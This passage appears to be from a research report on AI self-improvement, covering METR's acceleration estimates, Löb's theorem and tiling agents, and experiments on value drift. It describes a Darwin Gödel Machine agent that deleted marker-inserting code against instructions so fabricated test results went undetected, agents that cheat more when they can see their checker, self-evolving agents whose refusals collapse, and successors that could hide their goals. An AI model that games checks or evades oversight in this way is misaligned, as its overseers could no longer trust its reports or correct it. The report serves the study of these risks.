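4. About 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons comes from better software. The rest comes from more computing power, so the calculation leaves it out.

On these figures, doubling total research would cut the human-only share of the work from, say, 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and raise the ceiling about 11-fold. Efficiency would only slightly more than double, which is why Tadepalli expects it to be the bottleneck. The laboratory would soon have AIs able to do most of the research but might not be able to run enough of them.

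The central figure of 3.45 for the capability return is rather generous. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median was 2.01. The efficiency return was still the lower of the two in 80 per cent of runs. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of runs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are themselves rough judgements. Better data on efficiency would help most, because no runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

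The finding about the bottleneck is more robust than the 49 per cent, though it depends on the model's definitions. An AI that becomes better than any person at choosing research directions counts as more efficient, not more capable, because people could already do that task. The model also ignores experiments' need for computing power, which could stop an explosion even if both returns were well above one. And 96 tasks are a small sample for inferring the length of everything researchers do. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute have sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. They published only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings.

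### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though this finding applies to well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

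The published part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

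METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need much of this to calculate the returns. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

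METR was reasonably independent. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. More generally, benchmarks are becoming less able to distinguish the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

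Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company wrote in the private version that the true figure plausibly exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July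 models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. The filing deserves some weight because Anthropic can see the redacted data. But the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting faster progress, so the statement doesn't independently confirm that progress has doubled.

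### How much help a doubling takes

Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the report or see the redacted parts, estimates how much more:

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. With other plausible shares, twice to three times as fast is enough.
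2. Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to get through four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This fits well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI raises their productivity. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

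If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, AI already contributes a great deal to research at one company, but a tenfold increase in researchers' work only doubles progress. The next doubling would need another large increase. Whether progress compounds depends on better AI supplying that increase in time.

### Does the speed-up compound?

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would mean that each increase in speed helps produce the next. METR's main figure compares only two speeds, so it cannot show whether this is happening or whether the speed rose once and then levelled off.

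A new method can give AI a one-off acceleration without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and people developed them when AI could do little research on its own. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted held-out data on four measures of capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, again apparently because of reasoning models.

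The recent change is in addition to that one, since METR's comparison period began in March 2024. Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in pace, could explain the results for public models alone. He thinks the results for unreleased models rule this out. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That favours continuing acceleration, but the difference is small compared with METR's margin of error.

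Cotra's third step gives a better reason to suspect some compounding. If ideas get harder to find and the company hires people at its old rate, AI has to help more every month just to keep the pace doubled. This would be real feedback, though possibly only enough to keep the pace from falling.

Models can also improve at ordinary tasks without improving as much at research. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI agent from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An improver with a fixed strategy can produce better and better agents without getting better itself. To detect recursion, researchers would have to give successive models the same research problem and measure how well each one improves an AI system.

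Choosing which changes to try is also the part of the work that AI researchers have often expected to be hardest to automate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would generate ideas relatively easily but have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

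Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had seen the newest systems and watched earlier objections fail, but their employers depend on investors who like ambitious forecasts. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. Also, only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than as a poll. The most common constraint they named was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews.

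### Would it compound on the same chips?

Davidson returned to this question in *Updates from METR report* (2026), a week after METR's report appeared. He divides the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour has to turn into more effective research, and the research has to make AI more capable again. METR's report made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

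His reason is that the evidence is strong for the first stage and weaker for the others. AI has clearly added a great deal of labour. Since progress has roughly doubled without stalling for lack of experiments, he rejects the most extreme claims about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power could still become serious once labour has grown much further. Some algorithms may also show a benefit only in larger training runs, so discoveries could slow if the runs stopped growing.

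METR's finding of no clear bottleneck covered only the next 12 months. Globaia reports that METR's view changed several times during the work and that it may have missed some bottlenecks. METR also did not observe a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. It ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not show that progress would have accelerated if compute had stopped growing.

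The claim that software progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips has the least direct support of the three. The historical estimates of the returns are close enough to one that modest errors could change whether they imply acceleration, and Anthropic's computing power was not held constant during the measurements there.

A laboratory could test the claim by fixing the computing power of a few research teams, giving them each new model as it became available, and measuring whether their discoveries kept coming faster. The teams would have to avoid borrowing discoveries from colleagues with more chips, or the results would overstate what they could do with fixed computing power. If their pace levelled off, governments could slow a takeoff by limiting the supply of new chips, but if it kept rising, existing chips would be enough to sustain one.

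## Whether a mind can trust its rewritten self

Benchmarks can measure how capable a successor is, but they provide little evidence about its goals. An AI that wants to keep its goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, could still build a successor that abandons them because it cannot tell that the successor's goals are different. Hardly any of the original code may remain after many rewrites, so Yampolskiy suggests thinking of self-improvement as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Somebody has to check that the goals are the same, and in a fast takeoff only the AI itself may be able to check quickly enough.

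### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest possible check is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its makers know about its environment, and a utility function u that measures success. The search continues until it finds a new program together with a proof of this statement:

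u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep searching)

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers every other rewrite that the machine might find later. If waiting for a better one would give more utility, the statement is false, and the machine can't prove it from consistent axioms that describe the machine correctly. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the few steps it takes to change the code.

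Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some good rewrites, and with limited time it will miss many more. Engineers constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but could never prove, which undercuts Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying, that people cannot do much without a proof either. The guarantee also covers only the utility function that the machine was given, so if that function rewards the wrong thing, the machine will become provably better at pursuing it.

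Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. An outside observer can assume this, but the machine cannot prove it from those same axioms. This becomes a problem when the machine has to judge a successor that will act on proofs of its own.

### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

A more intelligent successor is useful because it will think of things its predecessor would have missed. If the predecessor could predict the successor's every action, it would already be just as intelligent. The predecessor therefore has to trust the successor without knowing exactly what it will do. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

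The usual mathematical model of a rational agent doesn't work for an agent deciding whether to build a cleverer successor. It assumes that the agent works out the results of every option and picks the best, but an agent can't work out everything a cleverer successor would do. It has to rely on general facts about the successor, as Deep Blue's programmers relied on knowing that it searched for winning positions. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. They thought real AIs were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

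Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". It would be natural for T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, or in words, "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Löb showed that this is impossible:

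If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In plain words, unless T can already prove a statement, it cannot prove that a proof of that statement in T would be trustworthy.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it proves □L → φ, because that is what L means. T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Together these give it a proof of φ.
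2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is L itself. T has therefore proved L, so it can prove □L, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### A careful machine that rejects its own copy

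Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. Let G be the statement that the water stays below 10 metres. The AI takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b → G. It considers handing control to a copy with the same rule, the same axioms and a faster processor.

1. To approve the copy, the AI has to prove in T that handing over leads to G.
2. It can't predict what the copy will do. It knows only that the copy will take an action b after finding a proof in T that b → G, so it knows □(b → G).
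3. To conclude that the water will stay below 10 metres, it needs to get from □(b → G) to b → G, whatever b turns out to be.
4. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T already proves safe. T cannot prove that shutting every gate in a storm is safe, so it cannot prove "if T proves that shutting every gate is safe, then it is safe".
5. The AI therefore can't prove that whatever the copy proves safe will be safe. It has to reject the copy, although the copy is exactly as careful as it is.

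The AI could check every action the copy takes, but then it would be doing all the copy's thinking. It has the same difficulty trusting its future self, because it can't prove in general that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true.

Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom would make the AI approve anything. If T contained □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including that shutting all the gates in a storm is safe.

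An AI can, however, trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be the original axioms, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. An AI that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The process stops after these three handovers, because the AI that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor.

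Despite this loss, the last AI might run the dam as well as the first, because all four systems contain the same facts about water and concrete. It could also have much better hardware. But each handover reduces the number that can follow. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would allow a million handovers, but somebody has to choose that number in advance. Starting at an infinite level only postpones the choice, since every descent through such levels ends after finitely many steps.

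Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. Better theorem provers wouldn't help, because the proof they would need to find doesn't exist.

### Partial ways out

The crudest solution is never to replace the proof checker. The dam AI could improve the part of itself that thinks up actions as often as it liked without proving anything about that part, because the original checker would still examine each action. But every action would need a proof that the old checker could follow, the checker's axioms would never improve, and the AI could not hand over full control to anything better.

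**Parametric polymorphism**, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, replaces the fixed number of levels with an unspecified number, κ. The dam AI now proves that the water will stay below 10 metres for the next κ days. It expects to hand over tomorrow to a successor that will prove the same for the κ days after that. The AI counts the successor's proof as covering only κ − 1 days, which avoids the circle in Löb's theorem. It then adds today, which it has checked itself, and the total is again κ days. Because κ is never given a value, every generation can use the same rules. However, each act of trust loses a step. This does little harm when the goal is to avoid a flood for any given number of days, but the AI still cannot fully endorse a system as strong as its own, and the method suits only goals that can tolerate this loss.

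Under **probabilistic reflection**, a system gives up complete certainty about its own beliefs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction if it knows them only to within an arbitrarily small margin. One such statement is "My probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If the probability were 0.4, the system would be certain that the sentence was true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it were 0.6, the system would be certain that the sentence was false, so the probability would have to be 0. The only stable value is 0.5, and the system has to remain unsure whether its probability is exactly 0.5 or slightly less. This loss of certainty is small, but no practical computer could run the system.

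**Logical induction** is a method for assigning probabilities to statements whose truth a reasoner hasn't worked out, and in principle it can run on a computer. A program may have its whole source code and still be unable to predict what the code will do, just as someone may know the definition of π without knowing its 87,653rd digit. Standard probability theory can't represent this ignorance, because it requires every logical consequence to be at least as probable as the facts that imply it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits from its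 prices. If it can't calculate distant digits of π, it will learn to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, because any other steady price would let traders profit.

The same pressure produces self-trust. Suppose the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 60 per cent on the condition that its own later probability for the statement is above 95 per cent. Roughly speaking, a trader could buy at 60 cents on that condition and sell later at 95. A theorem in the group's longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), implies that the reasoner's conditional probability will be at least 95 per cent, even if it currently thinks the statement unlikely. The reasoner makes a sensible exception for paradoxes, such as a sentence meaning "my later probability for this will be below 0.5". It considers this sentence very unlikely on the condition that the later probability is exactly 0.5, but gives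 it about 50 per cent on the condition that the later probability is merely extremely close to 0.5.

This comes closer than the other methods to the trust that a growing mind needs in its own later thinking. But the theorem holds only in the limit, as the reasoner thinks for longer and longer, and gives no time by which the reasoner's beliefs become reliable. It also covers only one process trusting its own later beliefs. It does not cover a successor with a different design, or one with the same beliefs and different goals.

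### A tiling theorem from 2025

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) moved from agents that rely on proofs to agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but had not shown that expected-value agents would trust their successors. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not want to modify the other. An agent's properties tile if its earlier self trusts its later self in this sense.

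An agent can have good reason to distrust itself. In one example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other self pressed red, its expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green. It therefore presses red, and its other self may do the same, although they would earn more if both pressed green. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself.

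The problem disappears for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one enormous calculation. Such an agent doesn't need to modify itself, because it can plan whatever behaviour the modification would have produced. But it also does no new thinking later, so it never has to trust a mind it can't predict. The more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes each choice when the situation arises. This agent knows its future self's rule for choosing but not the choice itself, and under certain assumptions it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

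Those assumptions are strong. The agent's rewards and punishments must depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Button problems like the one above must not arise, and each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how valuable its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the principle that a successor is unpredictable. They regard their results as mathematical sketches. They also think logical induction needs further conditions before it can provide this self-knowledge, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

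A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of future choices. If the agent can misjudge that value by at most 0.01, rewriting itself can look better than staying unchanged by at most the same amount. But the agent picks whatever looks best, so even an apparent advantage of 0.01 could make it rewrite itself. The note does not claim that tiling will succeed.

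### When the old goal no longer makes sense

Even perfect trust in a successor's reasoning is of little use if the successor cannot make sense of the goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an AI that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. When the AI adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms as separate objects. In that case the goal no longer refers to anything in the model, even though the AI has not rejected it.

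De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tested a remedy on a very small case. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program matches the new cells to the old ones so that the two models agree as closely as possible on what the agent will see and where its moves will take it. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell matched the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

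Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same matching would give full value to the new second cell and about half value to the third, though nobody chose that half value. De Blanc's method works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical when there are many. A goal that mentions people would be much harder to translate. If the AI's new model of the world included uploads, partial copies and merged minds, the old definition might not determine which of them count as people.

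An AI can avoid the crisis if its goal depends only on its inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. Schmidhuber's standard utility function, for example, adds up the rewards the machine receives as input. But such a machine has reason to take control of the reward signal, whatever happens to the world outside. Hibbard, who had earlier proposed machines that love people, suggested another approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The designers describe the things they care about, and the AI finds whatever matches the description in its learned model. The goal is then about the world, but the description still has to pick out the right things in a model the designers have never seen.

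In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the AI would treat the old definition as evidence of what its programmers meant, so it could ask them about the new cases. That seems the best of these answers while people can still understand the question. Once they can't, the AI has to translate its goal by itself, and logic alone does not determine which translation is faithful.

### Can anyone give values to something smarter?

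Some critics of the seed AI idea think these difficulties have no solution. They argue roughly as follows:

1. To keep its values, a seed AI has to put them into a successor more intelligent than itself, or build a mechanism that protects them there.
2. A more intelligent system can hide its real goals from a less intelligent one. It can also defeat the mechanism without touching it, for instance by leaving the part that stores the values intact and feeding it a simulated world.
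3. Reading the successor's code is not enough, because understanding a complicated program usually means running it, and the successor could mislead its examiner then too.
4. So no seed AI can keep its values as it improves, and one that understands this may lose its reason to improve at all.

The argument is right that once a successor is finished and cleverer than its predecessor, the predecessor can't safely rely on what it says. But a successor has a motive to deceive only if its goals are already wrong, and the predecessor decides how to build the successor before the successor can deceive anyone. Step 2 therefore shows that a mistake would be hard to detect afterwards, but not that a mistake is inevitable.

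Chess programs such as Deep Blue are a counterexample to the general claim, because their goal remains winning however far they surpass their programmers. But winning at chess is easy to define exactly, and nobody can define human welfare that precisely. The hard part is specifying the values and getting them into the system, even when the system isn't intelligent.

Supporters of the argument also point out that mammals do not have the values of fish and that children often reject their parents' values. But fish never tried to design mammals, and parents have far less control over a child's brain than a programmer has over code. These cases show that values change when nobody can hold them constant. They are better evidence about AI systems that train their successors than about systems that write their successors' code line by line, because training also shapes values only indirectly.

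*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an intelligence flexible enough for an unpredictable world could not let one rigid goal determine all its decisions, and that human values are spread throughout the organism instead of sitting in a separate module. This goes too far as a claim about every possible mind, since a mind can change its methods without changing its goal. A person can pursue a single aim for decades with great ingenuity. But the paper plausibly describes large language models as having values that come mostly from the many people who wrote their training text and do not reduce to one formula. An AI of this kind would have no neat statement G to prove things about, so it could not begin the dam AI's proof.

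### Systems that test instead of proving

Existing self-improving programs use benchmarks and statistical estimates instead of proofs, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine, a descendant of Schmidhuber's idea, rewrites its own code and tests the results on external benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so any practical system has to work without certainty.

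Löb's theorem does not stop an AI that accepts a successor for passing 10,000 tests, because that AI has not claimed to prove anything. The theorem is therefore a poor argument that self-improvement is impossible. It is an obstacle to one kind of guarantee, which Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 and which would hold over a billion changes in a row.

Tests give a much weaker guarantee. If a successor passes all of 10,000 tests, and the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. Over a billion decisions, that still allows up to 300,000 failures. A cleverer successor will also get into situations that its predecessor never thought of testing, and it may recognise a test and behave differently. A proof would cover those situations too, but only if its axioms described them correctly, a condition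 that is hard to meet for a system that acts in the real world.

How much the difference matters depends on how a takeoff happens. An AI that edited its own code thousands of times an hour could not test each change thoroughly, so it would need proofs most. A laboratory that replaces its model every few months makes far fewer changes, and people can study each new model for weeks before relying on it. If AI systems shorten the time between models, people will have less time to study each one unless somebody deliberately protects that time.

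Proofs could still have a limited use. An AI might prove that a new memory system returns exactly the same data as the old one, or that a successor can't alter the log of its own actions, and test everything else. Löb's theorem doesn't block these proofs, because they don't require the AI to trust its own logic in general. But they wouldn't show that the successor cares about people, which no one yet knows how to state as a theorem.

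## Whether learned values last when AI systems modify AI systems

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, Friendliness was an entry in the goal system, so the AI could check that it was still there after rewriting itself. Large language models contain no such entry. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model behaves roughly as its developers want. Its honesty is spread across the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry.

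A model cannot normally read its own weights, and even with access it would find numbers and no list of goals. It can describe its values, but the description is also a product of training and may not match its behaviour. To find out whether a modified version has the same values, the model has to test that version's behaviour, as an outsider would.

Today's systems also modify themselves in other ways than Yudkowsky imagined. As Liu and colleagues describe, they may change the weights, the memory and tools around the model, the tasks it practises on, or the process that makes the improvements. New written instructions can change what a model does without changing its weights. A successor may start from random weights, so somebody has to teach it good values again. Gandhi could keep his values by refusing a pill, but a model that helps to train its successor has to reproduce those values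 through a new round of training.

One part of the 2001 plan has become easier, because language models learn from ordinary text much of the difference between what people type and what they mean. But many of the old warnings about self-improvement assumed a program that edits its own source code. According to an article in the magazine Foom, researchers have largely not updated those warnings for modern AI, even as companies openly pursue self-improvement. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that this was "unconscionable".

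Recent experiments cover parts of the problem. Some test for drift, an unintended change in a system's values or behaviour. Others examine whether one model's traits pass to another (transmission), or whether a model acts to keep its values or pass them on (active preservation).

### Agents that learn on the job

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift in AI agents that improve themselves as they work. One agent, built on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and writing notes on the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent when given the notes. The share of requests that led to working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

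Drift can also be sudden. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and behaved well for the first half. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. In a related test, leading models with memories of past ratings often harmed the customer or the company by doing whatever had earned good ratings before. They did this in more than 60 per cent of cases with the memories and in none without them.

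The weights stayed the same in all these tests, so deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour. Self-training is more worrying because it changes the weights. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two small models every ten steps while the models invented coding problems and trained on their own solutions. Safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The researchers found that this kind of decline could happen even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before self-training.

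An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights or memory. Another agent improved its own working routine by making three attempts at each task and combining the results. Its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent because combining the results favoured detailed answers, and a complete piece of malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

These agents got better at narrow tasks over a few rounds, and none became noticeably better at designing AI, so the experiments are far from a takeoff. They resemble one in that the improvement process rewarded only competence. A laboratory that also tested for safety between rounds would probably catch a fall from 99 to 54 per cent, but it might miss a slow decline in something its tests didn't cover.

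### A machine that cheated on its test

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites its own code, is closer to the original idea of a seed AI. It started with one simple coding agent built around a version of Claude. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system tested the resulting agent and stored it in an archive of possible parents if it could still edit code. When choosing parents, the system favored agents with high scores and few offspring.

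The best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents were better at improving agents. But neither the language model inside the agents nor the procedure for choosing parent agents changed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the modification procedure.

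In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the machine to try to stop Claude from making up the results of software tests it had never run. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool, and a scoring program looked for imitations of those markers in Claude's text. One agent legitimately reached 1.67 points out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer detect the made-up results that Claude was still producing.

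Eurisko's rule that added its own name to other rules' discoveries had done much the same thing. Neither case shows that a system's values drifted, but a machine that selects parents by their scores will favour agents that cheat. If the score were meant to measure honesty, the machine could breed agents increasingly good at appearing honest. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmarks leave out safety. They also found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code that checked them.

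### What happens to values that nobody selects for

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested drift over hundreds of generations, which is practical only with tiny models. Each model writes out a program that trains its offspring, and occasional copying errors act as mutations. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that did not affect which offspring survived. After 300 generations, 26 of the 100 lines containing these facts had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. At that rate, about one change per thousand lines in each generation, half the lines would have changed after about 690 generations.

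A different lineage survived only by getting better at a simple game of catching falling blocks. It played perfectly after 107 generations, but parts of its copying machinery, which the game score didn't measure, got worse. Hintze concludes that traits adapt if selection rewards them and drift otherwise. If laboratories chose successors purely for ability, concern for people might drift as the facts did. The comparison is loose because these models had at most about a million weights, and because customers do reward some good values, since few want an assistant that lies.

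Hintze also let models copy their weights directly, with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 avoided this by disabling the line of code that caused mutations. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and could no longer adapt. A seed AI could likewise protect its values by never changing, but then it would not take off.

Larger models can at least rewrite their own instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six well-known models an empty system prompt and let them revise it repeatedly. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before every conversation. The models had no assigned goal in some of the 54 runs, and in others they were asked to become happier or simply better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of every model's runs, and none of the models adopted deception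 or power as a value. In one run, GPT-4o's prompt still included the shared values after 101 versions.

The details are less reassuring. In 22 of the runs, a later version of the prompt dropped wording about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had included. On average, models mentioned the user in 99 per cent of their prompts when they were trying to become better, but in only 31 per cent when they were trying to become happier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced one prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

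This tests drift in what models write about themselves, which may differ from what they do. The test is also easy to pass, because the same trained model wrote every version and could restore its usual values whenever they faded. Stroganov found that the models' final prompts resembled the values they named when simply asked. A successor with new weights would not have this source of stability.

The models were also poor judges of their own changes. GPT-4o described its revisions as major advances, but when Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of them, a blind judge could not reliably tell any pair apart. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse in eight comparisons and better in three. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. A system that can't tell whether a change has improved its answers is unlikely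 to notice a slight change in its values.

*Break Step* (2026) studies models that train on their own output, which does change their weights. Three of the eight models stopped writing coherently within three generations. The other five drifted slowly, and their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, rose by between a third and about 100 per cent. The drift was in language, and the models were getting worse, so the experiment resembles a takeoff only in that each generation learns from the last. The results suggest that errors can build up when nothing from outside corrects them.

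### Traits that pass from one model to another

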